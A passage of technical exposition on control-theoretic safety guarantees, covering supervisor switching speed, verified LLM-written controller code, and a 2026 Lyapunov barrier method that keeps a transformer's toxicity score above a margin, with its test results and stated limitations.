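If the model changes the controller's gains as well as its targets, the system can be unstable even when each setting is stable on its own, as with the first section's matrix A and its transpose. A disturbance can grow if the system alternates between those two at every step, but it shrinks if each stays in force for at least three steps, because A³ and all higher powers of A have operator norm below 1. A slow supervisor may therefore be safer than a fast one, although it bases its decisions on older data.

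The guarantees weaken as the model controls the plant more directly. Du and Chan describe one system, LLM4PLC, in which a language model writes code for industrial controllers and a verifier checks it before anyone runs it, so the usual proofs still apply. At the other extreme, the RT-2 model outputs a robot's actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee.

### A safety margin for generated text

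*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies Lyapunov's method inside the language model. It treats a transformer's layers as continuous time, so each token's vector moves along a smooth path. A classifier assigns a toxicity score to the last token's vector, and h is how far this score is below a chosen threshold. The controller can adjust only the first token's vector, which influences the last one through attention.

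Earlier barrier methods keep h from becoming negative but let it get arbitrarily close to zero. To keep it above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller makes the smallest adjustment that brings V back towards its value at a chosen level of h, here 0.3. They prove that h then never falls below 0.3, or below its starting value if that is lower.

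They tested this on a transformer with two tokens, one attention head and fixed matrices. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method. Neither method let h fall below zero, but two of the 150 runs with the new method broke the margin of 0.1 that the theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously, while the simulation updated it in steps. Singh and colleagues consider this mismatch a plausible cause but have not confirmed it.

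The proof also assumes that the adjustment can be as large as needed, that the score is smooth, and that the first token can always influence the score of the last one. At any given state, almost every choice of attention weights lets the first token move the last one in every direction, but weights that work at one state may fail at others. For example, if the influence were sin(x + w), with state x and weight w, almost every w would give a nonzero influence at a fixed x, but every w would give zero influence at some x. The condition therefore has to be checked for each trained model throughout the region where it will operate, and the guarantee no longer holds if the state leaves that region.

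If the filter uses a smooth substitute for the real classifier, the guarantee also requires a bound on the largest difference between the two, which must be subtracted from the margin. No such bound relates either classifier to whether people would find the text harmful. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the idealised model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". They haven't checked the assumptions on any pretrained model, and leave even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to future work.
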